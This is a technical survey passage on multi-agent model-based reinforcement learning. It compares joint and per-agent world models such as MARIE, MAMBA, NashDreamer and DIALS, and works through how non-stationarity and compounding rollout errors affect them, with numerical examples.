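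A model learned without rewards needs more data, but it can be used for many tasks. In the two-player analysis, one model can serve N reward functions, and the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of N. Most multi-agent world models instead learn the transitions and rewards of one task from data that the current policies collect, and they mainly need to be accurate for the joint actions those policies are likely to choose. The reward-free lower bound does not apply directly to them, but it shows why a joint model that must be accurate for every possible behaviour needs so much data.

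With few agents, learning a joint model can have the better guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, Liu, Yu and colleagues improve their bound to H³SAB/ε². With 14 actions each and episodes of 100 steps, this is about 700 times smaller than the V-learning bound, because it grows more slowly with episode length. With eight players, the comparison reverses, and the general joint bound is about 10⁶S times the V-learning bound. These ratios ignore constants, and a method may do much better than its upper bound.

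Both analyses make the strong assumptions that the numbers of states and actions are finite, episodes have a fixed length, and every player sees the full state. The number of states, S, may also grow with the number of agents, which adds a hidden dependence. If each of eight agents can stand in any of ten positions, there are 10⁸ combinations. V-learning avoids the product of the action counts but still has to learn a value for every state.

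The guarantees also concern equilibria, which can be poor outcomes for a team. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both choose X, 5 if both choose Y, and nothing otherwise. Choosing Y together is an equilibrium because neither agent gains by switching alone, but it earns only half of what is possible. Jin and colleagues guarantee a Nash equilibrium, in which the players randomise independently, only for two-player zero-sum games. In other games, V-learning finds a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal. Only the correlated equilibrium, the stronger of the two, requires A².

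The bounds assume that every agent sees the state, which is not true in most benchmarks for multi-agent world models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL*, attribute the extra difficulty of a Dec-POMDP partly to the effect of each agent's policy on what the others observe. We therefore cannot use the bounds to predict how many steps a neural world model needs in SMAC. Finding out requires experiments that compare joint and local designs that are otherwise as similar as possible.

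### Joint versions of MARIE and DIMA

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on SMAC scenarios with two to seven agents. They compared MARIE with a joint variant that learns from a single sequence of all the agents' observations and actions. They removed the aggregation module from this variant because the sequence already includes every agent's information. The joint variant had no marked difficulty with two agents, but its sample efficiency dropped significantly in scenarios with more than three. For the same imagined horizon, it had at least four times as many parameters as MARIE and took more than twice as long to train for the same number of real steps.

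The result is good evidence against this joint design, but weaker evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation, the exponential growth of the joint observation-action space, because other things also changed. In standard MARIE, all agents share one local model, so one real step with seven agents provides seven training examples. The joint variant receives one much longer example and has to learn how each agent behaves from its place in the sequence. It also has to generate many more tokens in succession, so an early mistake can affect more of the later predictions.

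Joint prediction does not inherently require the fourfold increase in parameters either, since a Transformer uses the same weights for every token, even when the sequence is seven times longer. Learned position markers add some parameters, but at MARIE's embedding size, 2,040 of them would add about half a million, compared with nearly eight million in the ten main layers. Most of the increase must therefore come from other features of the joint variant.

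The DIMA ablation was more favourable to joint models. It compared DIMA on continuous-control tasks with a conventional joint model that receives all the agents' actions at once. The two performed about equally well on average, but DIMA's final performance varied less. Zhang, Li and colleagues take this as a sign of more stable predictions, though they trained each method with only four random seeds per task, which is few for estimating a difference in variance.

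MARIE's ablation compares joint prediction with local prediction, while DIMA's compares two ways of giving the actions to a centralised model. DIMA's ablation has no decentralised alternative, so it cannot show that a joint model is as good as a local one. It does show that an ordinary joint model can be competitive when it predicts a compact global state instead of a long list of every agent's tokens.

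The effect of adding agents also depends on the task. A larger SMAC team means more units to simulate and more observations to predict, but a larger team in Multi-Agent MuJoCo may control exactly the same robot. Zhang, Li and colleagues divide the six joints of HalfCheetah, a running robot, among two, three or six agents. The robot's body, its six motor commands and the physics stay the same, so a joint model faces nearly the same prediction problem in all three cases. DIMA's average return fell by only 11 per cent between two and six agents, while MARIE's fell by more than half. MARIE's world model may not be the only cause of its drop, since dividing the robot also makes it harder for the policies to coordinate. But the results show that splitting a tightly connected system among more agents can reduce performance more with a decentralised model than with a centralised one.

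Continuous control may also make it easier to generalise to new joint actions. A slightly stronger push on a joint usually has a slightly different effect, so a network can interpolate between actions it has seen. In SMAC, consecutive action numbers can stand for attacks on different enemies. The data budgets also differ, with one million real steps in Multi-Agent MuJoCo and at most 400,000 in SMAC. Neither ablation isolates these factors. A cleaner test would keep the robot fixed while changing the number of agents, and separately add robots while keeping each one's actions the same.

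### MAMBA's shrinking advantage in Flatland

Predicting each agent separately does not guarantee that a method will scale. Egorov and Shpilman tested MAMBA, whose per-agent models exchange messages, on Flatland rail networks with 5, 10 and 15 trains. They compared it with a model-free method that won the reinforcement-learning track of the 2020 Flatland competition. This method already used communication and critics with additional information, which made it a harder baseline than independent learners. They removed the baseline's schedule for departing trains because the schedule changed the underlying task.

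| Trains | Real steps allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300,000 | MAMBA performed well; the model-free method still needed more data |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | MAMBA was still clearly ahead, but by less in sample efficiency |
| 15 | 1,500,000 | MAMBA learned more slowly and reached a similar level by the end |

Egorov and Shpilman suggest that the model-free agents benefited from learning directly from observations, whereas MAMBA's policies learned from noisier latent states. They also think that the largest setting required a more expressive world model and more data. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not separate them from the effects of larger maps and denser traffic, which accompanied the increase in trains. Each episode also has a new map, so the model has to generalise to unfamiliar rail networks as well as to more agents.

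In SMAC, by contrast, MAMBA beat its model-free competitors in both scenarios that Egorov and Shpilman chose because they had many agents, so a higher agent count doesn't always remove the advantage of a world model. The Flatland results show that local prediction and a small network are not enough if the model has to learn increasingly complicated interactions. A model-free method can then catch up, because it learns which actions work without predicting everything the other trains will do.

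### Limiting the model to nearby agents

In many large systems, most agents directly affect only their neighbours. A train's next move may depend on another train at the same junction but not on one at the other end of the network. If the model leaves out distant agents, the computation needed for each local prediction depends on the size of the neighbourhood rather than the size of the whole system.

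Suppose 100 agents stand in a line, each has 14 actions, and each is affected only by itself and its two immediate neighbours. A local model has to cover 14³ = 2,744 combinations of actions, and this number stays the same if another 100 agents join the line. The total computing time grows in proportion to the number of agents, because the program has to make a prediction for each one. If the agents follow the same rules, they can share one local model and all contribute data to it.

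Distant agents can still matter. A delayed train can hold up the train behind it, which then holds up another. In the line of agents, influence can travel one place per step, so after 15 steps an agent may be affected by 15 agents on either side. To predict this, the program has to run the local models together and pass each agent's predicted state to its neighbours' models before the next step. If it simulates one agent's trajectory in isolation, a neighbourhood of three is not enough.

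Influence often becomes weaker with distance without disappearing entirely. Leaving out distant agents then causes an error, and the local approach works only if the combined influence of all the excluded agents is small. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that agent j can change the probability of any event in agent i's next state by changing only its own state and action. If the model includes agents up to distance κ, its error for agent i from ignoring the rest is at most

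Σ cᵢⱼ, summed over all agents j farther than κ from i

Suppose an agent at distance d in the line has an influence of at most 0.1 × (1/2)ᵈ. A model that includes everyone up to distance 3 leaves out a total influence of at most 2 × 0.1 × (1/16 + 1/32 + …) = 0.025. The missing agents can therefore change any predicted probability by no more than 2.5 percentage points, however long the line is.

Some networks need influence to decay faster than this. Suppose each agent has three neighbours and the network has no loops, so there are 3 agents at distance 1, 6 at distance 2, 12 at distance 3, and so on. Each agent's influence halves with every step outwards, but the number of agents doubles, so the agents at each distance together add 0.15 to the sum. The bound then no longer guarantees that a small neighbourhood is sufficient. It would do so only if influence fell faster with distance than the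 number of agents rose.

MAMBA makes the stronger assumption that agents outside the neighbourhood have no effect on the next state, so its attention mechanism can ignore their messages. In Flatland, Egorov and Shpilman defined neighbours by proximity on the railway and let trains exchange messages only with their neighbours while acting. This limited communication, but during training the world model still had to learn to predict the next states of all the trains, so local messages did not remove the difficulty that appeared with 15 trains.

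Neighbourhoods are not useful in every task. Egorov and Shpilman did not test local communication in SMAC because its battles require coordination among all the agents, and they note that a map can also be too small for distance to matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues expect that even DIMA may have difficulty with teams of hundreds, and they propose dividing the agents into groups. As with neighbourhoods, either what happens outside a group must have little effect on the predictions made within it, or the model must receive a summary of it.

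## Why a per-agent model goes out of date as the other agents learn

A local model does not receive the other agents' actions, so it can only average over what they did in its training data. When they learn to behave differently, the correct average changes, and the model's predictions become wrong even though the rules of the environment have stayed the same.

### The average inside a local model

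Suppose every agent can observe the full state s. Let a⁻ⁱ stand for the actions of all agents except i, and let π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ | s) be the probability that those agents choose them. The environment's transition function P depends on everyone's actions. A model that receives only s and aⁱ can do no better than to predict

pⁱ(s′ | s, aⁱ) = Σ π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ | s) P(s′ | s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ)

where the sum runs over every combination of the other agents' actions. The expected reward has the same form:

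rⁱ(s, aⁱ) = Σ π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ | s) R(s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ)

P and R never change, but π⁻ⁱ changes whenever the other agents update their policies. A larger network or more data from the old policies would not help, because the correct prediction depends on the other agents' current policies. Papoudakis and colleagues call this problem non-stationarity, meaning that the transition and reward functions each agent perceives change as the others learn. In the earlier StarCraft example, the local model gave the enemy a 0.7 chance of dying because agent 2 fired 70 per cent of the time. If agent 2 learns to fire 95 per cent of the time, the correct prediction becomes 0.95.

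Small policy changes can add up in a large team. Suppose seven teammates who never used to retreat each start to retreat 2 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that at least one of them retreats at a given step rises from zero to 13 per cent. If a single retreat is enough to lose the position, the local model's prediction is off by 13 percentage points.

When agents see only part of the state, the other agents' policies determine what those agents will do now and also affect what the hidden part of the state is likely to be, because their earlier actions helped produce it. For example, an agent in an empty corridor may need to predict whether a teammate is waiting behind the next door. The answer depends on where its teammates usually go, so a change in their policies makes the model wrong about the present as well as the future.

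### Chance and hidden information

Randomness in the environment also makes predictions uncertain, but it does not make a model go out of date. If a shot hits with probability 0.8, a model trained on enough shots will predict 0.8, and that prediction will still be correct later in training.

Hidden information does not make a per-agent model go out of date as long as the other agents' policies are fixed. Agent i then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a hidden state, which includes everything the other agents have seen and done. A longer history may reduce the uncertainty, but the correct prediction for each history stays the same. If the other agents' policies change, the model can go out of date even when nothing is hidden except the actions they are about to take.

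To tell these causes apart, one could freeze the other agents' policies, collect new data and retrain the model. This would remove the error caused by training on the agents' old behaviour, but the uncertainty from chance and hidden information would remain.

### Rock-paper-scissors with doubled payoffs

The effect is easy to calculate in the version of rock-paper-scissors where all payoffs double whenever anyone plays paper. The table lists one player's nine payoffs, followed by each action's average payoff against two different opponents.

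| Own action | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average if the opponent plays at random | Average if the opponent always plays rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Paper | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Scissors | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1/3 | −1 |

Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, scissors is the best action and earns 1/3 per round. If the opponent switches to rock, scissors loses 1 and paper becomes the best action. A local model trained on the earlier rounds still predicts +1/3 for scissors, so a policy trained in it will keep playing scissors. The nine joint payoffs do not change, so a joint model that has learned them needs no retraining.

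A small change in the opponent's play is enough to reverse the ranking. If the opponent plays rock 40 per cent of the time instead of 33, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, scissors and paper both earn 0.2. If the opponent shifts any further towards rock, the outdated model recommends the wrong action.

At the game's equilibrium, both players choose rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 20 per cent and scissors 40 per cent. Every action then earns 0 on average, so a player with an accurate local model has no reason to keep to these proportions. But if the player drifts from them, the opponent can profit. With a joint model, the training program can simulate how the opponent would respond, even if neither player has tried such a policy in the real game.

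### NashDreamer's argument for joint training

Holeček and Lisý argue that joint training is mathematically necessary for learning a sound, stationary world model in adversarial games. Their three premises concern the identifiability of actions, the entanglement of policy with dynamics, and exploitation by the opponent.

A learner that can't see the opponent's actions has to infer them from their effects to work out the rules of a game. It can do this only if, for a given state and action of its own, each opponent action leads to a different distribution over next states. If two opponent actions have the same effect, no amount of data can distinguish them. Holeček and Lisý concede that this is harmless for a model that only predicts forwards, because the next state is the same either way. World models used for imagination predict forwards, so this condition matters little for them by itself.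 Identifying the opponent's action afterwards is also not enough. In the example, each row of the payoff table contains three different numbers, so a player can work out from its reward what the opponent has just played. The local model still can't predict the reward, because it has to do so before the reward arrives.

The entanglement premise is central to the argument. An opponent who always plays rock produces the same data as a one-player game in which rock earns 0, paper earns 2 and scissors loses 1. A local model would fit both equally well, so we cannot use its predictions to separate the rules from the opponent's habits. The same follows from the averaging formula, because many combinations of π⁻ⁱ and P give the same pⁱ.

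A joint model avoids the ambiguity, but it still needs varied data. If the opponent always plays rock, the model can learn only three of the nine payoffs. If both players choose at random, they need about 25 rounds on average to produce all nine combinations. Holeček and Lisý note that agents with a joint model can explore widely when they collect real data and still train on their current policies in imagination.

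The premise about exploitation is that a strong opponent will choose the actions for which the model is most wrong. In the example, an agent that has trained against random play settles on scissors, and its opponent then learns to play rock. This explains why an outdated model can be especially harmful in a competitive game, where the other player gains from the mistake. However, the opponent only has to respond to the agent's policy and doesn't need to know its model, so a predictable policy from a model-free method is just as easy to exploit.

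Hidden information can make the damage worse. Holeček and Lisý give the example of Battleship, in which players secretly place their ships. A local model might learn a correlation between a player's own layout and those of past opponents, and use it to predict where a new opponent's ships are. If the player's shots contradict this prediction, the model no longer has a sensible state from which to simulate the rest of the game.

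Although its wording suggests more, the argument shows only that a model cannot reliably separate the environment's dynamics from the other player's behaviour without information about that player's actions. Playing well does not require this separation. Regularised Nash Dynamics (RNaD), NashDreamer's default policy-learning method, provably converges to an equilibrium without a world model.

### The reward error in NashDreamer's test

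Holeček and Lisý compared joint and local versions of NashDreamer's model on the doubled game, using the same architecture, training objective and optimiser for both. They trained each version for 1,000 gradient steps with ten random seeds. One appendix lists scissors instead of paper as the doubled action, but this only relabels the game, so the calculations below are unaffected.

Within 100 steps, both the joint and the local model had learned when the game ends and which actions are legal. Both also learned to predict the observations, the joint model after about 200 steps and the local model after about 600. None of these depends on the opponent's action in this game, so the result does not show that local models can predict observations in general. The rewards do depend on the opponent's action, and the joint model's reward error fell to zero while the local model's rose to about 1.0.

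Some of this error is unavoidable because the score is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual reward, so even a model that predicts the correct average will have an error in every round. For example, scissors against a random opponent earns a reward of −1, 2 or 0, so a prediction of the average, 1/3, is off by 4/3, 5/3 or 1/3. Over all actions, a perfect local model would have an average error of 1.19 if both players chose at random, and 0.96 if both played the equilibrium. An error of 1.0 is therefore close to what a perfect local model would have.

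However, this explanation does not fit well with how the error changed during training. NashDreamer's reward network starts by predicting zero, which should give an error of about 1.11 under random play, yet the reported error rose to 1.0. The score is an average over steps, so it may include a step that carries no reward. In that case, the unavoidable error would be only half as large, between 0.48 and 0.59, and the local model would have done much worse than one that predicted the correct average reward. The error of a perfect local model would settle the question, but Holeček and Lisý do not report it.

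In either case, the local model failed to recover the payoffs. An average can still be useful, because a policy needs only the average reward of each action to respond well to the current opponent. A more informative test would compare the local model's predictions with the correct averages and measure how well policies trained in each model play.

### Fixed partners and known policies

If the other agents never change, the correct average over their actions stays the same. In SMAC, for example, the enemy's program is fixed, so only the learning teammates can make a per-agent model go out of date.

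A model for fixed policies can also be much simpler than a full model of the environment. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, show this by distinguishing models of an environment from models of an agent coupled to its environment. An environment model has to predict the observations that follow any possible sequence of actions, whereas a model of the coupled system has to predict only the sequences that occur when a particular agent acts in that environment.

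In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and the other leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent receives a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose the readings are correct 80 per cent of the time. If the first reading after a reset is 1, the bit is 1 with probability 0.8. A second reading of 1 raises the probability to 0.94, and a third to 0.985. An agent could leave the bit unchanged for any number of steps, so an environment model has to distinguish infinitely many beliefs about the bit.

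Baltieri and colleagues then connect this environment to a controller that leaves the bit alone only once or twice before resetting it. The agent gets at most three readings between resets, which can lead to only seven different beliefs about the bit. The model of the coupled system is therefore finite, although the model of the environment is infinite.

The same distinction applies to a game if we treat all the agents together as the controller. A joint world model describes the environment, because it takes every agent's action as input. A per-agent model falls between the two types. It can predict the effects of different actions by its own agent, but the other agents' behaviour is built into those predictions. This may allow a simpler model, but only while the others behave as before. If the controller in the example began to leave the bit alone for ten steps at a time, the finite model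 would have no states for many of the resulting beliefs.

These results support using policy-dependent models when partners are fixed or change more slowly than the model can be retrained. They offer less support for using them during joint training, when every agent is supposed to change. Baltieri and colleagues also demonstrate the difference in complexity only with a small constructed example, which does not show how much simpler a model of StarCraft or a robot team could be.

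Cooperative training offers another way out, because the training program has access to every agent's policy and recorded actions. It can use them to correct old data. Suppose the buffer contains rounds of the doubled game against a random opponent, who now plays rock 60 per cent of the time and the other actions 20 per cent each. The program can give each old round with rock a weight of 0.6 ÷ 1/3 = 1.8, and every other round a weight of 0.6. The average for scissors becomes

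(1.8 × −1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.6 × 0) / 3 = −0.2

which is correct for the new policy. This technique is called importance sampling. Papoudakis and colleagues describe an early use of it in model-free learning, which significantly improved the results of independent learners on a StarCraft task.

The correction works best when policies have changed only a little. If the opponent now always plays rock, two thirds of the old rounds get a weight of zero. With several other agents, the program has to multiply their weights together, and if the state is partly hidden, it also has to include the weights from earlier steps. A few examples can then dominate the average. When Holeček and Lisý used importance weights to train policies on replayed games, they had to cap the weights in Battleship to stop the gradients from diverging.

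### Using every agent's actions

A more direct remedy is to give the model all agents' actions. If the full state is also visible, the sum over the other agents' actions a⁻ⁱ disappears, and the model can learn P itself.

If the state is partly hidden, the model also needs every agent's past observations and actions. Given these, the policies that chose the actions provide no further information about the hidden state, so the correct prediction doesn't depend on them. A model that receives the current joint action but only one agent's history still has to estimate what the others have seen and done. That estimate depends on their policies, so the model can still go out of date. A summary of the other agents' information prevents this only if it includes everything relevant to the prediction.

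When a model receives joint information, the correct prediction for a given input stays the same as the agents learn, so old experience remains valid evidence about the environment. The model still needs new experience because the agents reach new states and try new joint actions.

Old behaviour can also enter imagined games through their starting points. In poker, a raise becomes weaker evidence of a good hand once the opponent has learned to bluff. If an imagined game starts from a raise in an old recording, the opponent's hidden cards reflect the earlier strategy. The player would then train on the wrong mixture of hands, even with a perfect joint model. To avoid this, Holeček and Lisý start every imagined game from the beginning, which they acknowledge makes the method harder to scale to very long games.

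### Favouring recent experience

A local model can put more weight on recent data, as MATWM does. In *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the world model trains on sequences of 64 steps, and the probability of drawing a sequence falls exponentially with its age. But MATWM draws the starting points for imagined trajectories uniformly from the whole replay buffer. The idea is that an old observation is still a useful starting point if an up-to-date model predicts what happens next.

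Suppose an opponent plays 10,000 rounds of the doubled game at random and then 1,000 rounds of rock. The correct value of scissors is now −1, but a local model that weights all rounds equally would estimate it at +0.21. If the weights decay so that the average age of the data is 500 rounds, about 86 per cent of the weight falls on the recent rounds, and the estimate becomes −0.82. However, this estimate is only as precise as one based on about 1,000 equally weighted rounds, instead of 11,000. Faster decay would make the model more current but noisier, and could cause it to lose information about rare events.

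MATWM performed worse without this scheme in all seven environments tested. The following results are win rates in SMAC, in per cent:

| Scenario | Recent data favoured | All data weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 83 | 74 |
| 8m | 65 | 52 |
| so_many_baneling | 74 | 59 |

The paper attributes the larger drop in 8m to slower learning, which leaves more outdated behaviour in the buffer. The results all point in the same direction, which suggests that favouring recent data helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the paper's main results, the complete system won 86 per cent of games in so_many_baneling, 12 points more than in this comparison. This gap between two sets of results for the same system is almost as large as the 15-point effect of removing the scheme.

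Favouring recent data shortens the delay but cannot eliminate it, because the agents have to act before there is any data on their new behaviour. MATWM's performance sometimes dipped during training and then recovered. The paper suggests that the world model had temporarily fallen behind the policies, but does not test this explanation. It also acknowledges that training each agent separately in imagination could make non-stationarity worse, since the model may still be reproducing the other agents' old behaviour.

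### Predicting the influence on a local region

A model can also be split into a part that goes out of date and a part that does not. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (Suau, He and colleagues, 2022) does this for systems such as city traffic, where each agent controls one region and the regions affect one another through only a few variables, called influence sources. For a traffic light, these are four yes-or-no values that indicate whether a car will enter from each incoming lane. Given these values, information about the rest of the city does not help predict what will happen next at the intersection.

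The local prediction is then

p(x′ | l, a) = Σ T(x′ | x, u, a) I(u | l)

where x is the state of the region, a the agent's action, l the history of local states and actions, and u the influence sources, over which the sum runs. This has the same structure as the averaging formula, with u in place of the other agents' actions. The local dynamics T stay the same when the other agents learn, and only the influence distribution I can change. In this system, called DIALS, T is an existing simulator and a neural network learns I, so DIALS is only partly a learned world model.

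Separating the two parts helps because different policies can have the same influence. If two timing plans at the next intersection send cars with the same probabilities after every local history, they are equivalent for this light. If other agents cannot affect the influence sources at all, the network never needs retraining.

Even an outdated influence distribution can lead to the right policy. Suau and colleagues prove that if two influence distributions differ by at most ξ, the values they imply differ by at most

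R̄ × k(k + 1)/2 × ξ

where R̄ is the largest possible reward in absolute size and k the number of steps remaining. With 15 steps and ξ = 0.01, the limit is 1.2 times the largest reward. If the best action is always ahead of the alternatives by more than twice this amount, both distributions give the same optimal policy. The guarantee weakens quickly over longer periods, because the limit grows with the square of the number of steps.

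The experiments used a traffic network and a warehouse, each with 4, 25, 49 or 100 agents. In the warehouse, each robot collects items from the shelves around its own 5 × 5 region and shares each shelf with a neighbour. The influence sources are the positions of the robot's four neighbours, since a neighbour can take an item before the robot reaches it. Suau and colleagues trained the agents for 4 million steps, either together in a simulator of the whole system or separately in local simulators. DIALS periodically ran the current policies in the full simulator to collect new data for the influence networks.

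The table gives the hours needed to train 100 agents, depending on how often the influence networks were retrained:

| Training method | Traffic | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| DIALS, retrained every 100,000 steps | 26.1 | 51.0 |
| DIALS, retrained every 500,000 steps | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| DIALS, retrained every 1 million steps | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| DIALS, trained once at the start | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Full simulator | 261.1 | 468.5 |

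With retraining every million steps, traffic training took less than 6 hours, compared with more than 10 days in the full simulator. Most of the saving comes from running the local simulators in parallel. Frequent retraining reduces this saving because each round of data collection requires the full simulator. With retraining every 100,000 steps, these rounds took 22 of the 26 hours of traffic training.

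The best retraining interval differed between the two tasks. In traffic, the agents performed worse when the networks were retrained less often than every million steps. In the warehouse, training the networks once was enough, and retraining them every 100,000 steps made the agents worse. That single training took place before the robots had learned anything, so they practised with neighbours that behaved as if untrained. Their influence networks were highly inaccurate by the end, yet the policies matched those trained with updates every 500,000 or 1 million steps. Untrained networks led to poor policies in both tasks, so the agents did need some information about their neighbours.

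Suau and colleagues suggest that infrequent updates help because they give each agent a stable problem to solve. If one robot happens to neglect a shelf, its neighbours may learn to rely on the items there, and their policies lose value when the robot changes its habits. Agents in separate simulators do not react to such temporary behaviour until the next update. The comparison of intervals is good evidence that frequent retraining can do harm, because only the interval changes. It does not directly test the proposed mechanism, and they say that firmer conclusions would need more theoretical work.

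DIALS also requires a good local simulator, a full simulator for collecting data, and a designer who knows the system well enough to choose the influence sources. The regions must interact through only a few variables, which would be difficult to arrange in a StarCraft battle where any unit may attack any other. Memory use is higher too, as 100 local warehouse simulators needed about 20.8 gigabytes in total, compared with 0.6 for the full simulator.

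Prediction error alone is not a reliable guide to when a model needs retraining. In the warehouse, the influence networks' error fell even without updates, because the robots' movements became more predictable as they learned. An outdated model can therefore appear to improve while falling further behind a retrained one. Even a large gap between the two may do no harm, as the warehouse policies show.

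## How prediction errors build up over imagined steps

Even a model kept up to date with every agent's policy makes small errors, which can grow over an imagined trajectory because each prediction becomes the input to the next. This compounding error is one reason multi-agent systems often imagine no more than about 15 steps at a time.

### From one error to a wrong trajectory

In imagination, the model's own predictions gradually replace the real history it received during training. If the model places a StarCraft unit slightly too far from an enemy, it may then predict that the unit's shot is out of range, so the enemy survives and kills a second unit. Within a few steps, the imagined battle can reach situations that no recording contains, where the predictions are even less reliable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the problem, such as training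 several models and trusting them less where they disagree, but concludes that none eliminates it.

How fast errors grow depends partly on the environment. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state, and let L be the most by which one step can multiply an existing gap between two states. After H steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

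*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this rate of growth, which goes back to work by Asadi and colleagues in 2018. With ε = 0.01 and 15 steps, the limit is 0.05 if L = 0.8, 0.15 if L = 1, and 0.72 if L = 1.2. L is below 1 in systems where differences fade, such as a robot joint that friction brings to rest, and above 1 in systems where small differences grow, such as a battle in which one hit point decides whether a unit survives.

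Policy training can add to the problem because it favours actions that look good in the model, including those that look good only because of the model's errors. Suppose 14 actions are equally good, and the model's estimate of each one's return has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.7 too high. Two such agents have 196 joint actions, and the highest estimate among those will be about 2.7 too high on average. A neural network's errors are not independent across similar actions, so the real effect may be smaller, but having more joint actions still gives the policies more errors to exploit.

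### The return bound for short rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, analysed how far a single agent should trust its model. Their method, model-based policy optimisation, is the one that MAMBPO later adapted to teams. Each of its branched rollouts runs the current policy in the model for k steps from a real state. They proved that

η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2rₘₐₓ [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m/(1 − γ) ]

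where

- η[π] is the expected return of the current policy π in the real environment.
- η_branch[π] is its expected return under the branched scheme, in which the old policy acts in the real environment up to the branch and the current policy then acts in the model.
- rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor.
- ε_π is the largest difference, over all states, between the current policy and the one that collected the data.
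- ε_m is the model's one-step error on the states that the current policy visits, averaged over those states and taken at the worst time step.
- k is the number of imagined steps.

Both differences are total variation distances, the most by which two probability distributions can disagree about any event.

The first two terms in the brackets add up to γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)². They represent the cost of starting from old experience, and they shrink as the rollout gets longer. The last term is the cost of model error, which grows with every step. Going from k to k + 1 steps changes the total in the brackets by

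(ε_m − γᵏε_π)/(1 − γ)

so an extra step improves the guarantee only while γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is 0.05, but only 11 steps if it is 0.09. At 0.1 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all.

These numbers show the direction of the trade-off, but they don't determine the best k. In the 69-step case, the guaranteed return is about 1,700 rₘₐₓ below the imagined one, even though no return can exceed 100 rₘₐₓ. This guarantee is too loose to predict how well the policy will do.

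The bound also requires the model's error under the current policy, whereas ordinary validation data come from the old one. Janner and colleagues first proved a version that uses only the error on old data and assumes the worst about how it grows as the policy changes. Under that version, the best choice is always k = 0, which means not using the model at all. They then trained models on different amounts of data and measured how quickly the error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error rose more slowly with more data. They use this measurement to justify k > 0, because the theory alone does not.

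Janner and colleagues' experiments also favoured short rollouts. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but these produced worse policies than shorter ones did, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate to learn from effectively. They found little sign that the Hopper policy exploited the model's errors, since its imagined and real returns were highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. They suggest that short rollouts leave the policy few errors to exploit.

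### Errors that pass between agents

With several agents, prediction errors can spread between agents as well as over time. *Models as Agents* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens in MAMBA, where each agent's model receives information from all the others. If the model for agent 1 predicts the wrong position, that position becomes part of every other model's input at the next step. An error in one model can therefore affect the whole team after a single step, even if the other models have been accurate until then.

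If each model receives information only from its neighbours, an error spreads more slowly, just as real influence does. But a model may also be wrong about which agents are neighbours. If it mistakenly places two trains at the same junction, it creates a connection through which errors can pass. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) studies how errors about the parts of a system interact with errors about the links between them.

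Separate predictions can also contradict each other, as with the enemy that is dead for one agent and alive for another. Contradictions become more likely as the team grows. If the enemy has a 50 per cent chance of dying, two agents' samples agree half the time, four agents' samples all agree 12.5 per cent of the time, and eight agents' samples less than 1 per cent. The contradictory result then becomes the input to the next step. No real battle produces such an input, so the models have no training data for what should follow.

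Egorov and Shpilman considered predicting the agents one after another, so that each prediction could use the earlier ones. They rejected this for MAMBA because it would slow training considerably and prevent the agents from updating their models independently when they act. Instead, they added a training objective that makes it easy to recover an agent's last action from its latent state. This encourages each latent state to depend mainly on its own agent's behaviour, which makes separate prediction more reasonable. However, when several agents witness the same event, their models still sample its outcome separately, so the samples can disagree.

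### Eight agents that are each right 99 per cent of the time

Suppose each agent's prediction is right 99 per cent of the time at every step, independently of all the others. For one agent, the probability that every prediction in a 15-step trajectory is right is 0.99¹⁵, or 86 per cent. With eight agents, all 120 predictions must be right, and the probability falls to 0.99¹²⁰, or 30 per cent. Shortening the trajectory to 5 steps raises the probability for eight agents to 67 per cent.

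| Agents | 5 steps | 8 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 92% | 86% |
| 4 | 82% | 72% | 55% |
| 8 | 67% | 53% | 30% |

To match one agent's 86 per cent over 15 steps, a team of eight would need each prediction to be right 99.87 per cent of the time, about one eighth of the single agent's error rate. If the error rate stayed the same, the team would have to stop after fewer than two steps to match that 86 per cent.

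If the agents' errors are correlated, more trajectories are completely right. In the extreme case where all eight predictions fail at the same steps, the probability of an error-free trajectory stays at 86 per cent however many agents there are. Some correlation is likely when agents share one network, because a situation that the network has learned badly may affect several of them at once. The average number of errors per trajectory is still 1.2, but with fully correlated errors only 14 per cent of trajectories contain a mistake, and those have 8.6 on average, compared with 70 per cent and 1.7 when errors are independent.

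Errors can also be negatively correlated across agents. If no two agents' predictions ever fail at the same step, the probability for eight agents is 29 per cent, almost the same as with independent errors. Independence is therefore close to the worst case at this level of accuracy, as long as an error at one step doesn't make later errors more likely. That condition fails when errors compound, because after one error the model often has to predict from a situation unlike those in its training data.

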